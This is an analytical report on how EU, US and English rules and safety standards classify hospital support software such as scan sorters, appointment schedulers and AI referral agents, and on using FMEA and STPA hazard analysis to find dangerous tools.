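To decide how much checking each kind of hospital software needs, regulators usually sort tools into classes and attach fixed duties to each class. Some rules assign the class by what the maker intends the tool to do, and others by the worst harm its failure could directly cause. A program that looks for bleeding on brain scans belongs in a strict class by either test. A program that books appointments usually belongs in a lenient class or in none, because its purpose is administrative and a wrong booking doesn't injure anyone by itself.

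With either test, the class usually belongs to the product, while the danger depends largely on the place where people use it. Three tools show how much this matters:

- A worklist sorter examines head scans and moves those with suspected bleeding to the front of the radiologist's queue.
- An appointment scheduler takes a doctor's order for a follow-up visit and finds a free slot, without judging urgency.
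- A referral agent is a general AI model that a hospital has connected to its mailbox and booking system. It reads each referral letter, picks a department and marks the letter urgent or routine.

The EU rules below apply only to AI. The American and English rules cover ordinary software too.

### Safety components in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as risk management and human oversight. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III.

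The worklist sorter is high-risk under Article 6(1) because EU device law normally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Since the sorter qualifies as a medical device, nobody needs to decide whether it is also a safety component.

For other tools, the definition of a safety component matters more. The Act originally defined it as a part that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure would endanger people or property. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both criteria but narrowed the first. A part now fulfils a safety function only if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety".

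Under a new Article 6(1a), AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of service efficiency, automation, convenience and similar aims are not safety components. Most schedulers seem to fit that description, but Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety", even if its stated purpose is efficiency or convenience.

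The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give the example of a gas appliance. AI that makes the appliance burn fuel efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though it has no safety purpose. AI that only plans when the heating comes on is not a safety component, because its failure leaves people with a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission also counts false negatives and "timing or latency errors" as failures, and these are the usual faults of sorting and scheduling tools.

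Even so, the override does not apply to the appointment scheduler. A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a regulated product or to certain infrastructure, and a hospital's scheduler normally belongs to neither. The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components in "critical digital infrastructure", road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not list hospitals.

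Under the European Commission's draft, the infrastructure entry covers an AI system only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a member state has officially designated the operator as critical. If FirstEnergy's alarm program had used AI, it would probably have qualified, because it was meant to detect dangerous conditions on the grid. Cloudflare's bot detector probably would not qualify, because the draft excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity.

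Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Having a substitute is one aspect of coupling. But during the 2014 emergency-call outage, Intrado's second hub was available for six hours before anyone switched to it. An assessor would need to ask how, and how soon, staff would know to use the backup.

### Emergency triage and the exemption for narrow tasks

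Point 5(d) of Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), covers AI systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" or to dispatch emergency services or set priorities among dispatches, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A tool still falls under this entry when a person makes the final decision. The draft guidelines treat software that flags life-threatening calls in a telephone queue as high-risk, even though a call-taker decides what to do. They also treat a tool that orders patients in an emergency department as high-risk.

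The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, places several auxiliary components outside the entry. AI that schedules medical appointments falls outside because it "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". AI that estimates recovery times for bed management also falls outside. AI that carries emergency calls across a network is excluded, even if it affects whether the service is available, because it is not "inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes".

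Two cases from earlier sections count against two of these examples, although neither involved AI. A follow-up appointment for a patient at risk of suicide was lost in VA's unknown queue, and Intrado's call counter stopped more than 6,600 emergency calls. The draft is stricter about roads, where it treats AI that gives some road users priority at traffic lights as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It seems inconsistent to count that risk but not the risk of losing the call that summons the ambulance.

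Article 6(3), quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 6*, then exempts some systems on the Annex III list. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets one of four conditions. Two of the conditions are that it performs "a narrow procedural task" or "a preparatory task to an assessment". The other two concern improving work that a person has finished and spotting patterns in past decisions.

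The European Commission interprets this exemption strictly. A looser reading could have exempted nearly every auxiliary component, since by definition these components make no final decision. The Commission counts sorting school applications by the grade applied for as a narrow procedural task, but not scoring or ranking them. The exemption also never applies to profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's health, so a tool that scored emergency patients from their records could hardly qualify.

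Summarising tools are treated more leniently. For example, AI that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits is exempt, because the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. But an official with forty cases a day has a strong incentive to read only the summary, which, as with context compaction, doesn't show what was left out. The exemption is safe if officials open the reports, and a regulator could check this from access records.

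The European Commission's draft comes closest to addressing coupling in its rule on combined AI systems. If several systems together materially influence a decision in a listed use, the draft treats them as one system, and a part that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. The rule explicitly covers AI agents, so in an agent that ranks emergency patients, the summariser and the router would count as one system with the ranking model. Parts that are "genuinely separable" and do not shape the decision stay exempt.

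Point 5(d) does not apply to the referral agent, because ordinary referrals are not emergencies. If the agent only picked a department, it would resemble a tool that tells an authority which official should assess a benefits application, another example that the Commission places outside Annex III. But the agent also judges urgency from a patient's symptoms, so it may well be a medical device, and could then be high-risk in the same way as the worklist sorter.

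It is less clear who would carry the duties. Under the draft, a general AI system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission warns that if the maker does exclude those uses and a hospital uses the system for one anyway, the hospital can become the legal provider. The Omnibus requires the original maker to tell such a new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital could therefore take on the provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

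### What the Omnibus postponed

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the change to late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and rising costs. The guidelines are also unfinished. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

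If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a tool before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private clinic could therefore install an old triage tool in 2031, see its backlog grow from one week to thirteen, and still have no duties under these rules, because a longer queue does not change the tool's design.

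### Device law in the United States

Regulation in the United States depends first on whether software is a medical device, and the worklist sorter is one. In 2018 the FDA authorised a stroke-detection tool from Viz.ai and created a category for radiological triage software, which it placed in the middle of its three risk classes. Under the regulation for this category, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases".

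A tool that meets those conditions cannot discard a scan, but it can still delay one. In the busier of the two radiology departments modelled earlier, an urgent scan that the tool misses waits 45 minutes longer than it would have without the tool.

Appointment schedulers are not medical devices under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now excludes software "for administrative support of a health care facility", and its examples include appointment schedules and laboratory workflow. The FDA can still regulate some of the other excluded software as a device if serious harm to health is reasonably likely. It cannot do this for administrative software, even for a scheduler that is losing track of patients.

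A separate exclusion covers clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the worklist sorter cannot use it. The software must also let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

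The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, replaced its 2022 guidance on how the agency applies these criteria. According to Covington, critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions that were arguably not in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and note that the agency did not ask for public comment first. Software can still attract oversight if its labelling or functions suggest time-critical use, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

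If the referral agent suggested an urgency level to a nurse and showed the sentences it was based on, the agent's maker could argue that it was excluded decision support. That argument would fail if the agent booked patients on its own, because no professional would review its recommendations.

The review criterion sensibly addresses whether anyone would notice a failure, which is one of the four questions about auxiliary components. It works less well for a false negative, such as an urgent letter marked routine. Being able to review a recommendation helps only if somebody has time to do it, and a nurse with limited time will check the letters marked urgent and leave the routine pile, which contains the dangerous mistakes, for later.

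Regulating tools by their intended use leaves another gap. A company that sells a general model for office work makes no medical claim about it. If a hospital then connects the model to its mailbox, patients may depend on a triage tool that nobody submitted to the FDA.

### IEC 62304 and England's clinical safety standards

IEC 62304 is an international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It dates from 2006, and an amendment in 2015 changed how manufacturers assign its three safety classes. A second edition has been in preparation for years, so the classes may change again. Under the 2015 version, a manufacturer works through these steps:

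1. Assume that the software will fail, however unlikely that seems.
2. Ask whether the failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. If it could not, the software is in class A.
3. If it could, take account of protections outside the software, such as hardware, separate programs or clinical procedures. If they make the remaining risk acceptable, the software is still in class A.
4. Otherwise, choose class B if the possible harm is a non-serious injury and class C if it is death or serious injury.

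The third step partly accounts for the surrounding system. Suppose a department reads every head scan within 20 minutes, whether or not the sorter flags it. That procedure limits the delay if the sorter misses a bleed, so the manufacturer might justify class A or B. In a department where unflagged scans wait almost four hours, the same sorter would belong in class C.

However, the manufacturer normally chooses one class for the product before it knows how long scans will wait in each hospital. The cautious choice is class C, which requires the most detailed design work. A less cautious manufacturer could choose a lower class by assuming that hospitals follow a particular reading procedure, which some will not do on a busy night.

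The class also governs only how carefully engineers write, test and maintain the software. That care helps against bugs, such as a label that never reaches the worklist, but it does much less about a model that misses one bleed in five, because that can happen even when the code works as designed.

England has two standards that assess risk by hazard instead of by product class. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a written safety case and a log that rates the severity and likelihood of each hazard. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with safety training, oversees the work. The current versions date from 2018. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI tools that write clinical notes still required compliance with both.

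These standards suit auxiliary components better in two ways. They cover health IT that is not a medical device, so an appointment scheduler used in patient care can fall within them. DCB0160 also requires each hospital to examine its own installation, so the hospital can consider its backlog, staffing and the other programs that depend on the tool. But the quality of that examination depends on how complete the list of hazards is. A team that asked only how the scheduler could crash would miss the possibility that the software accepts an order and never delivers it.

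### The three tools compared

| Regime | Worklist sorter | Appointment scheduler | Referral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2027 and 2028 | Caught, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Not caught; the draft examples place it outside | Possibly caught, because it judges urgency; probably not if it only picked a department |
| US device law | Caught, because it analyses medical images | Not caught; administrative support | Depends on its intended use and on whether a professional reviews its output |
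| IEC 62304 | Applies; the class depends partly on outside protections | Does not apply, because it is not a device | Applies only if it is a device |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Apply | Apply if the hospital uses it in patient care | Apply, including to the hospital that assembled it |

Only the English regime covers the scheduler. The others exclude it because of its category, without requiring anyone to find out what a lost appointment would do to a particular hospital's patients. Every regime covers the sorter, which is reasonable, but a quiet department and an overloaded one receive the same product with the same approval. The agent's position is the least settled, because its maker did not design it for medicine and the hospital may not think of itself as a manufacturer.

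### Frontier safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test for severe risks and how they will respond to any they find. These frameworks are organised around dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act likewise regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, but it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

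A typical worklist sorter or scheduler contains no frontier model, so these frameworks would not cover it. The model inside the referral agent might be tested extensively, but for other dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It limited its tracked categories to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that were also either immediate or impossible to remedy.

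One hospital's misfiled letters fall far below that scale. A fault shared by 1,000 clinics, like the update imagined earlier, would leave about 3,000 urgent patients in the wrong queue, which might approach the threshold if many of them were seriously harmed. But the harm would build up over months, and staff could limit it by rereading the letters, so it would still fit the criteria poorly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists four risks that providers of the most capable models must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers are also expected to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety. Under that clause, a provider could study what would happen if hospitals using its model all missed the same kinds of patients.

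The code also requires a provider to decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. People in these roles could make sure that the company warns hospitals before it updates a model, or publishes how often its agents lose instructions, though they cannot know how long patients wait at a clinic in Lyon. Frameworks designed for weapons and loss of control should not be extended to every referral letter, but no other part of the system obliges a model's maker to consider such uses if its terms exclude them.

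### Is it reasonable to class tools by purpose?

Classifying tools by purpose lets a company predict which rules will apply, because it knows what its product is for before it starts work. Manufacturers couldn't plan for a class that changed with a clinic's backlog. After a bad winter, an ordinary scheduler could become a regulated product in January and go back to being an office tool in June.

Strict rules add costs and can also harm patients. In the earlier model of a radiology queue, the sorter saved urgent patients a total of 36 minutes for every minute that a missed patient lost. If an expensive approval process kept such a sorter out of a crowded hospital, many more patients would wait longer than the sorter would have delayed. The EU narrowed its definition partly because the old one risked covering more systems than their dangers justified.

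The argument about staff time is weaker when the alternative is a quick screening. Suppose a hospital runs 200 programs that sort, schedule or route, and a full safety assessment of each takes 100 hours. Assessing all of them would take 20,000 hours, which no hospital would do. Assessing only the ten in the law's strict class would take 1,000 hours. If staff instead spent an hour answering the four questions about each program, then fully assessed the 15 most worrying, the total would be 1,700 hours. That is 70% more than assessing only the ten in the strict class, but less than a tenth of the time needed to assess everything, and it gives the hospital a chance to find the dangerous calendar.

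Predictability is a good reason to limit a manufacturer's duties, but not to exempt the hospital, which can look up its own waiting times. A sensible division would keep classifying products by purpose and make each hospital responsible for how it connects them, roughly as DCB0129 and DCB0160 already do. However, the most overloaded hospitals, where the tools are most dangerous, would have the least time for this work.

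Classifying tools by their stated purpose also gives companies an incentive to describe a triage tool as something more mundane. The EU's draft limits this by taking into account a product's advertising and overall presentation as well as its terms of service. The European Commission notes that a provider has a lot of control over the result of the purpose test and less over the failure test. Keeping the failure test was therefore probably the most valuable thing the Omnibus did for auxiliary components, although the test applies to very few of them.

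No one yet knows whether any of these regimes prevents more harm than another. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, and comparing countries would be difficult because their hospitals differ in many ways besides software rules. Denmark or Spain could run an inexpensive study before December 2027 by having a few hospitals screen all their sorting and scheduling tools, then counting how many of the worrying ones fall outside the Act.

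## How hazard analysis could catch the danger

A hospital can look for dangerous tools even where the law does not require it. Safety engineers do this through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts with the system's parts and lists how each could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, the team starts with the harm and works back to the unsafe instructions and missing information that could lead to it.

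Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 referral letters a month. An AI tool reads each letter, chooses a department and labels the letter urgent or routine. A booking program then offers the patient an appointment. Each month, 100 of the letters describe urgent patients, and the tool labels five of those as routine. As in the backlogged clinic, urgent patients wait one week and routine patients wait thirteen.

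### A part-by-part analysis

In an FMEA, the team gives each possible failure three scores: how severe its effect would be, how often it is likely to happen, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a "risk priority number". If each scale runs from 1 to 5, the number can be anything from 1 to 125. A first attempt at the referral tool might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Severity | Frequency | Hard to detect | Product |
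|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record matcher | Attaches a letter to the wrong patient's file | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Department router | Sends a letter to the wrong clinic | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Priority sorter | Puts letters in the wrong order | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Booking link | Stops working | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

If the team works on everything above 30, it will leave the sorter alone. But in this hospital, the first visit to a specialist comes after thirteen weeks. An untreated cancer could be fatal by then, so the severity score should be 5 instead of 2. Nobody would notice the mistake in time, so the detection score should also be 5. The product is then 100, the highest in the table. The team may miss this because the direct result of a wrong order is only that one patient sees a specialist later than another, which makes a severity score of 2 easy to defend. It may also expect the specialist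 to spot the mistake at the first visit.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes FMEA as following each failure from the lowest part up to its effect on the whole system. A team that did this using the hospital's waiting times would probably reach the higher score, but a manufacturer that does the analysis before selling the tool has no waiting times to use.

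The choice of cut-off also matters. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies from a field of medicine that has used these methods since 2007. Three-quarters used FMEA. Most scored on scales up to 10, and their cut-offs ranged from 20 to 300, so the reviewers warn against comparing the numbers between hospitals. Sixteen studies added a separate rule for severity, which keeps a rare but deadly failure on the list even when its product is low. That rule would not keep the sorter on the list, because the sorter's severity score is wrong.

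Some delays occur without any part failing. If the tool correctly flags more letters as urgent during a bad winter, every routine patient waits longer, including the five it mislabels as routine each month. A team that lists only broken parts would miss this kind of delay.

### Working back from the harm

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE. It suggests starting with four to six losses, which are outcomes that someone affected by the system wants to avoid. For the referral tool, these could be death or lasting harm from late treatment, a breach of privacy, wasted appointments, and the loss of family doctors' trust.

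The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- An urgent patient waits longer than the illness allows.
- A referral is on no list that anybody works through.
- The tool stops, and staff cannot sort the letters fast enough by hand.

Delay can still get too little weight at this stage. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, links the general hazard "Patient treatment is delayed" only to reputational damage, but links two narrower hazards, a late start and delays during treatment, to physical harm. A team that had stopped at the general hazard would have treated delay as only a reputational problem.

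Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who instructs whom and who reports back. In words, the hospital's diagram looks like this:

| Who or what | What it controls | What information comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The number of appointments and the tool's settings | The average wait each month |
| Family doctor | Whether to refer the patient | An automatic receipt |
| Referral tool | The department and label for each letter | None |
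| Nurse | Corrections to labels | Only the letters marked urgent |
| Booking program | The date of each appointment | Whether the patient accepted it |
| Specialist | The patient's treatment | The patient's true condition, at the first visit |

The last column already shows several problems. The specialist discovers that a label was wrong, but that information doesn't reach anyone who could correct the tool. The nurse could correct a label but never sees the routine pile. The tool has no data on the queue, so it would label a letter the same way whether the routine wait was one week or thirteen.

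The diagram also shows how much power the tool has. Rismani and colleagues point out that an AI alert meant to support a doctor in effect controls the doctor if the hospital makes its use compulsory. The booking program acts on every label from the referral tool, so the label sets the date unless a person steps in, even though the tool makes no final medical decision.

### Four ways an instruction can be unsafe

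The analysts consider four ways each instruction in the diagram could cause a hazard. Two of the tool's instructions show how this works.

| Type of unsafe instruction | "Treat this letter as urgent" | "Add this referral to the clinic's list" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An urgent letter stays in the routine queue | The referral reaches no clinic |
| Given wrongly | Routine patients fill the urgent appointments | The referral reaches a clinic that does not treat the illness |
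| Too early, too late or out of order | The tool labels the letter before a worrying test result arrives | The referral arrives after the clinic has filled its urgent appointments |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because labelling happens once | The tool stops after one failed attempt, or resends until the booking program is overloaded |

Under the PHASE guideline, a full entry also includes the circumstances that make the instruction unsafe, which the FMEA row had no place to record. The first entry would read: "The tool does not mark a letter urgent when the patient may have cancer and the routine wait is thirteen weeks."

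The analysts then look for causes. The tool may have learned from letters that state the urgency in the first line, while some local doctors put it at the end. Its settings may date from a time when the routine wait was short. A correct instruction may also fail to arrive, as happened with orders in the VA's unknown queue. For each cause, the analysts write a constraint, a rule the system must follow to prevent that cause from leading to harm.

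### From constraints to safeguards

| Constraint | Safeguard | Mechanism it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patient waits without limit while others move ahead | A maximum wait that overrides the label | Reordering | Appointments that newer urgent patients would have had |
| Every referral sent reaches a clinic's list | A daily match of referrals sent and received | Silent loss | Staff time to chase mismatches |
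| Somebody learns of a stuck referral in time to act | An alarm on the age of the oldest case | Silent loss and very long waits | False alarms |
| Resending never overloads the booking program | A limit on retries | Overload | A few referrals to enter by hand |
| Staff can sort letters without the tool | A monthly practice day | Shared dependencies and lost skills | About five hours a month |
| The analysis fits the hospital as it is now | A new assessment when load or connections change | Tightening coupling | Repeated work for the analysts |

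A maximum wait works well when few patients reach it, as in the Hamburg X-ray simulation. In this hospital, almost every routine patient would reach a four-week limit and move to the front, and new urgent patients would have to wait behind them. A fifteen-week limit would protect anyone whom the booking program kept passing over, but it would not help the five mislabelled patients, who get appointments after thirteen weeks. To find them early, a nurse would have to reread the routine letters as they arrive. At three minutes each, 1,900 letters take 95 hours a month, more than half a full-time job.

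The daily match has to compare individual referrals, because a duplicate letter would hide a lost one if staff compared only totals. The list of letters sent must come from the family doctors' own systems, since the tool cannot list a letter it never received. If one letter in a hundred fails to match, usually for a harmless reason such as a late upload, staff have one case a day to chase. Letters in the wrong department would still match, but the hospital could catch some of those by making each clinic accept or return every referral within two days.

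The hospital might set the age alarm to go off when any urgent referral has waited ten days without an appointment. The alarm also needs an owner. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed their own design for monitoring an AI product and found that nothing ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it after too many notifications. The alarm could also send its owner a short daily message, even when nothing is wrong, so that a missing message would show that the alarm had failed. FirstEnergy's operators had no way to notice such a failure in 2003.

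The system can stop retrying after the second attempt and send the referral to a clerk. If the booking program fails for an hour, about a dozen letters end up on the clerk's list, which is little work. But the list is also a queue where referrals can be forgotten, so the age alarm has to cover it.

On the practice day, a nurse sorts the day's 100 letters by hand while the tool runs as usual. Over a year, the nurse would read about 60 urgent letters, and the tool would have mislabelled about three of them. That is too few to measure the tool's error rate, but those three patients would get earlier appointments.

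Rismani and colleagues advise updating an analysis when the control diagram changes. A growing backlog doesn't change the diagram, so the hospital needs a second trigger, such as a 50% rise in the routine wait. Supplier updates could be too frequent for a full analysis each time. As a quicker check, the hospital could keep 200 old letters that turned out to be urgent and run them through every new version before using it on patients. If an update doubled the tool's misses, it would label about 20 of the 200 as routine instead of 10.

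Nearly all of these safeguards add work. Hindmarsh and colleagues found the same in radiotherapy, where studies most often recommended changes to procedures (62% of studies), extra checks (54%) and training (44%). Few studies proposed redesigning a process to remove the source of an error, and sometimes only the equipment's vendor could have done so. The referral safeguards likewise leave the thirteen-week queue in place. Cutting the routine wait to three weeks would make most of the tool's mistakes less dangerous even if nobody found them, but the hospital would have to pay for many more appointments.

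### Whether STPA finds more than FMEA

Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Eight appeared only in the FMEA and eleven only in the STPA (the paper's diagram shows nine, but its detailed list has eleven). Both methods found similar numbers of software hazards. None of the hazards found only by FMEA came from interactions between parts, while about two of those found only by STPA did. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, but it has no step for ranking hazards, so it gives a team with limited time less help in deciding where to start.

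Sulaman and colleagues concluded that STPA and FMEA gave similar results overall. A different person did each analysis, so some of the differences may come from the analysts. The system was simple and involved little human input, and neither analysis found a hazard from human error. A hospital referral involves many more people, which should favour STPA, but this comparison does not test that.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Counting matching entries once, FMEA found 19 distinct hazards, and STPA found 11 of those, or 58%. If STPA also found 58% of all the hazards that exist, its 22 hazards imply a total of about 38. The two lists together contain 30, so about eight would be missing from both. The true number is higher if some hazards are hard to find by any method, and lower if the two methods tend to find different kinds of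 hazards.

The number of findings is a poor guide to whether FMEA or STPA is better. One radiosurgery study in Hindmarsh's review identified 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios with STPA. A single failure mode can correspond to several scenarios, so the longer list may not be more complete. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which is a different method from FMEA.

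For AI, the most detailed study is the one behind PHASE. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems:

- In the Netherlands, a linear model warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The lead author used a published paper and conversations with people who had built the system.
- In Canada, a program that learns by trial and error sets insulin doses. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.
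- Artists use image generators to make storyboards. The lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants.

The sepsis model is the closest to an auxiliary component, since a doctor makes the final decision. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still be harmed if a doctor misunderstood an alert. Rismani and colleagues could see this only by analysing the data, the model and the doctor together. For the image generators, they listed 47 unsafe control actions, many of which involved one team giving another its safety requirements late or not at all. They also found a kind of cause they consider specific to AI, in which retraining or wider use changes what a model does while the safeguards stay the same.

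These results show that STPA can be used on quite different AI systems and that it finds problems outside the model. Rismani and colleagues did not measure how many more hazards it finds than FMEA. The lead author carried out the analyses and drew the conclusions about the method, and the co-authors reviewed them. Graduate students piloted the guideline, which helped improve its wording. None of the studies described here followed a system afterwards to see whether fewer people were harmed.

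Other work on STPA and machine learning is mostly about vehicles and robots. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers and found only two that covered a system's development as well as its operation. Analyses that cover only operation leave out causes such as training a referral tool on letters from a different region.

### Language models as analysts, and AI agents as subjects

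A full STPA takes many hours, but language models can do some of the work of listing losses and hazards. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 145 possible losses for 20 groups of people and then 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. With a person supervising, it merged the hazards into 50 distinct ones. Some were useful and unexpected, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions.

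People still had to decide which hazards mattered, and Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50. Their position paper gives one example and does not compare the list with an expert's. In a hospital, a model may be most useful for suggesting hazards that a tired team would have skipped. Reviewing a long list also takes time. If a nurse and an engineer spend five minutes on each of 1,159 hazards, they need almost 100 hours.

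A tool that helps with safety analysis can itself be unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools, including the language model, the software that validates its answers and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a call to the model that nobody logs, two documents that come from different versions of the model, and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors. All of these arise in the software around the model, so a test of the model would miss them. A referral tool could have the same faults. For example, if half of its letters went to an old version of the model and half to a new one, two identical patients could get different labels.

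*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the most advanced AI models and lists eight hazards. One is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This could easily happen with the referral tool. Suppose it at first only suggests labels for a nurse to approve, and an upgrade then lets it book appointments directly. The written procedure might still require the nurse's approval, even though the appointment letter has already gone out.

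Neumann and Singh, who gave the earlier example of a workplace chatbot, propose auditing the interactions between components by tracing how data changes as it passes from one to the next and by testing different configurations. They also distinguish effects that build up through components from those that build up because different organisations each control one part. In the referral example, the supplier sees the model and the hospital sees the bookings, but neither sees what the family doctor's software cut from the letter.

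Neumann and Singh set out a research agenda and have not tested such an audit, but a simple version would be cheap. Each month, the hospital could send 20 letters about invented patients through the whole chain, record the department, label and appointment date each letter receives, and then cancel the bookings. It would have to keep some details secret, since a supplier who knew the letters could tune the tool to them. Neumann and Singh also warn that publishing the details of safety components can help attackers.

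### What an analysis can miss

The results of a hazard analysis depend on where the analysts draw the system's boundary. If the supplier draws it around the software, the analysis leaves out the backlog, so a wrong label looks minor. If the hospital draws it around its own departments, the analysis will include the backlog but may miss how family doctors respond. Doctors who learn that routine patients wait thirteen weeks may start to describe more patients as urgent, which fills the urgent queue and makes the label less useful.

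The level of detail in the analysis also matters. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) analysed an underwater robot at three levels: the whole system, the development of its AI model, and the inside of the model. It traced the model's low accuracy to causes such as mislabelled training images, which a study of the whole robot would not have revealed.

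Experts in hazard analysis are scarce. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method run a small trial, in which one or two people analyse a single threat and compare the results with those of current techniques. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. Few hospitals employ such a person. In Hindmarsh's review, only a third of the studies used a facilitator, and in eight studies physicists did the analysis without other radiotherapy staff. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work on the same system and comparing their lists, which helps catch hazards that one analyst might miss but multiplies the work.

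No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. The National Academies note that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system, but an AI system in an open environment will keep encountering things its designers did not foresee, including new diseases. Repeating an analysis often lengthens the list. Hindmarsh and colleagues describe an American study in which the first FMEA identified 127 failure modes and the second identified 159. A hospital should therefore treat a finished analysis as a list of the problems known so far, and keep alarms triggered by results, such as the age of the oldest case, to catch problems missing from the list.

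### A proposed screening test

A hospital cannot analyse every supporting program in this depth. The following test is a proposal, and nobody has tried it in practice. It turns the four questions about auxiliary components into estimates that a small team can make in about an hour:

1. **Dependence:** What is the worst that could happen to a person if the output were wrong, late or missing?
2. **Slack:** How long could the fault last before that harm became likely?
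3. **Notice:** How long would it take for somebody to notice, without relying on the program's own reports?
4. **Substitute:** How long would it then take to switch to another way of working?

If the worst outcome of a fault is less than serious injury, the program passes. Otherwise, the team adds the time needed to notice the fault and the time needed to switch. If the total is longer than the fault could safely last, the program needs a full analysis. The estimates below assume that an urgent patient can safely wait two weeks.

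| Program | Safe duration of a fault | Time to notice | Time to switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral tool, thirteen-week routine wait | 2 weeks | 13 weeks | 1 day | Full analysis |
| Referral tool, one-week routine wait | 2 weeks | 1 week | 1 day | Passes for now |
| Intrado's call counter, 2014 | Minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | Full analysis |
| Meeting-room calendar | No serious injury | Not needed | Not needed | Passes |

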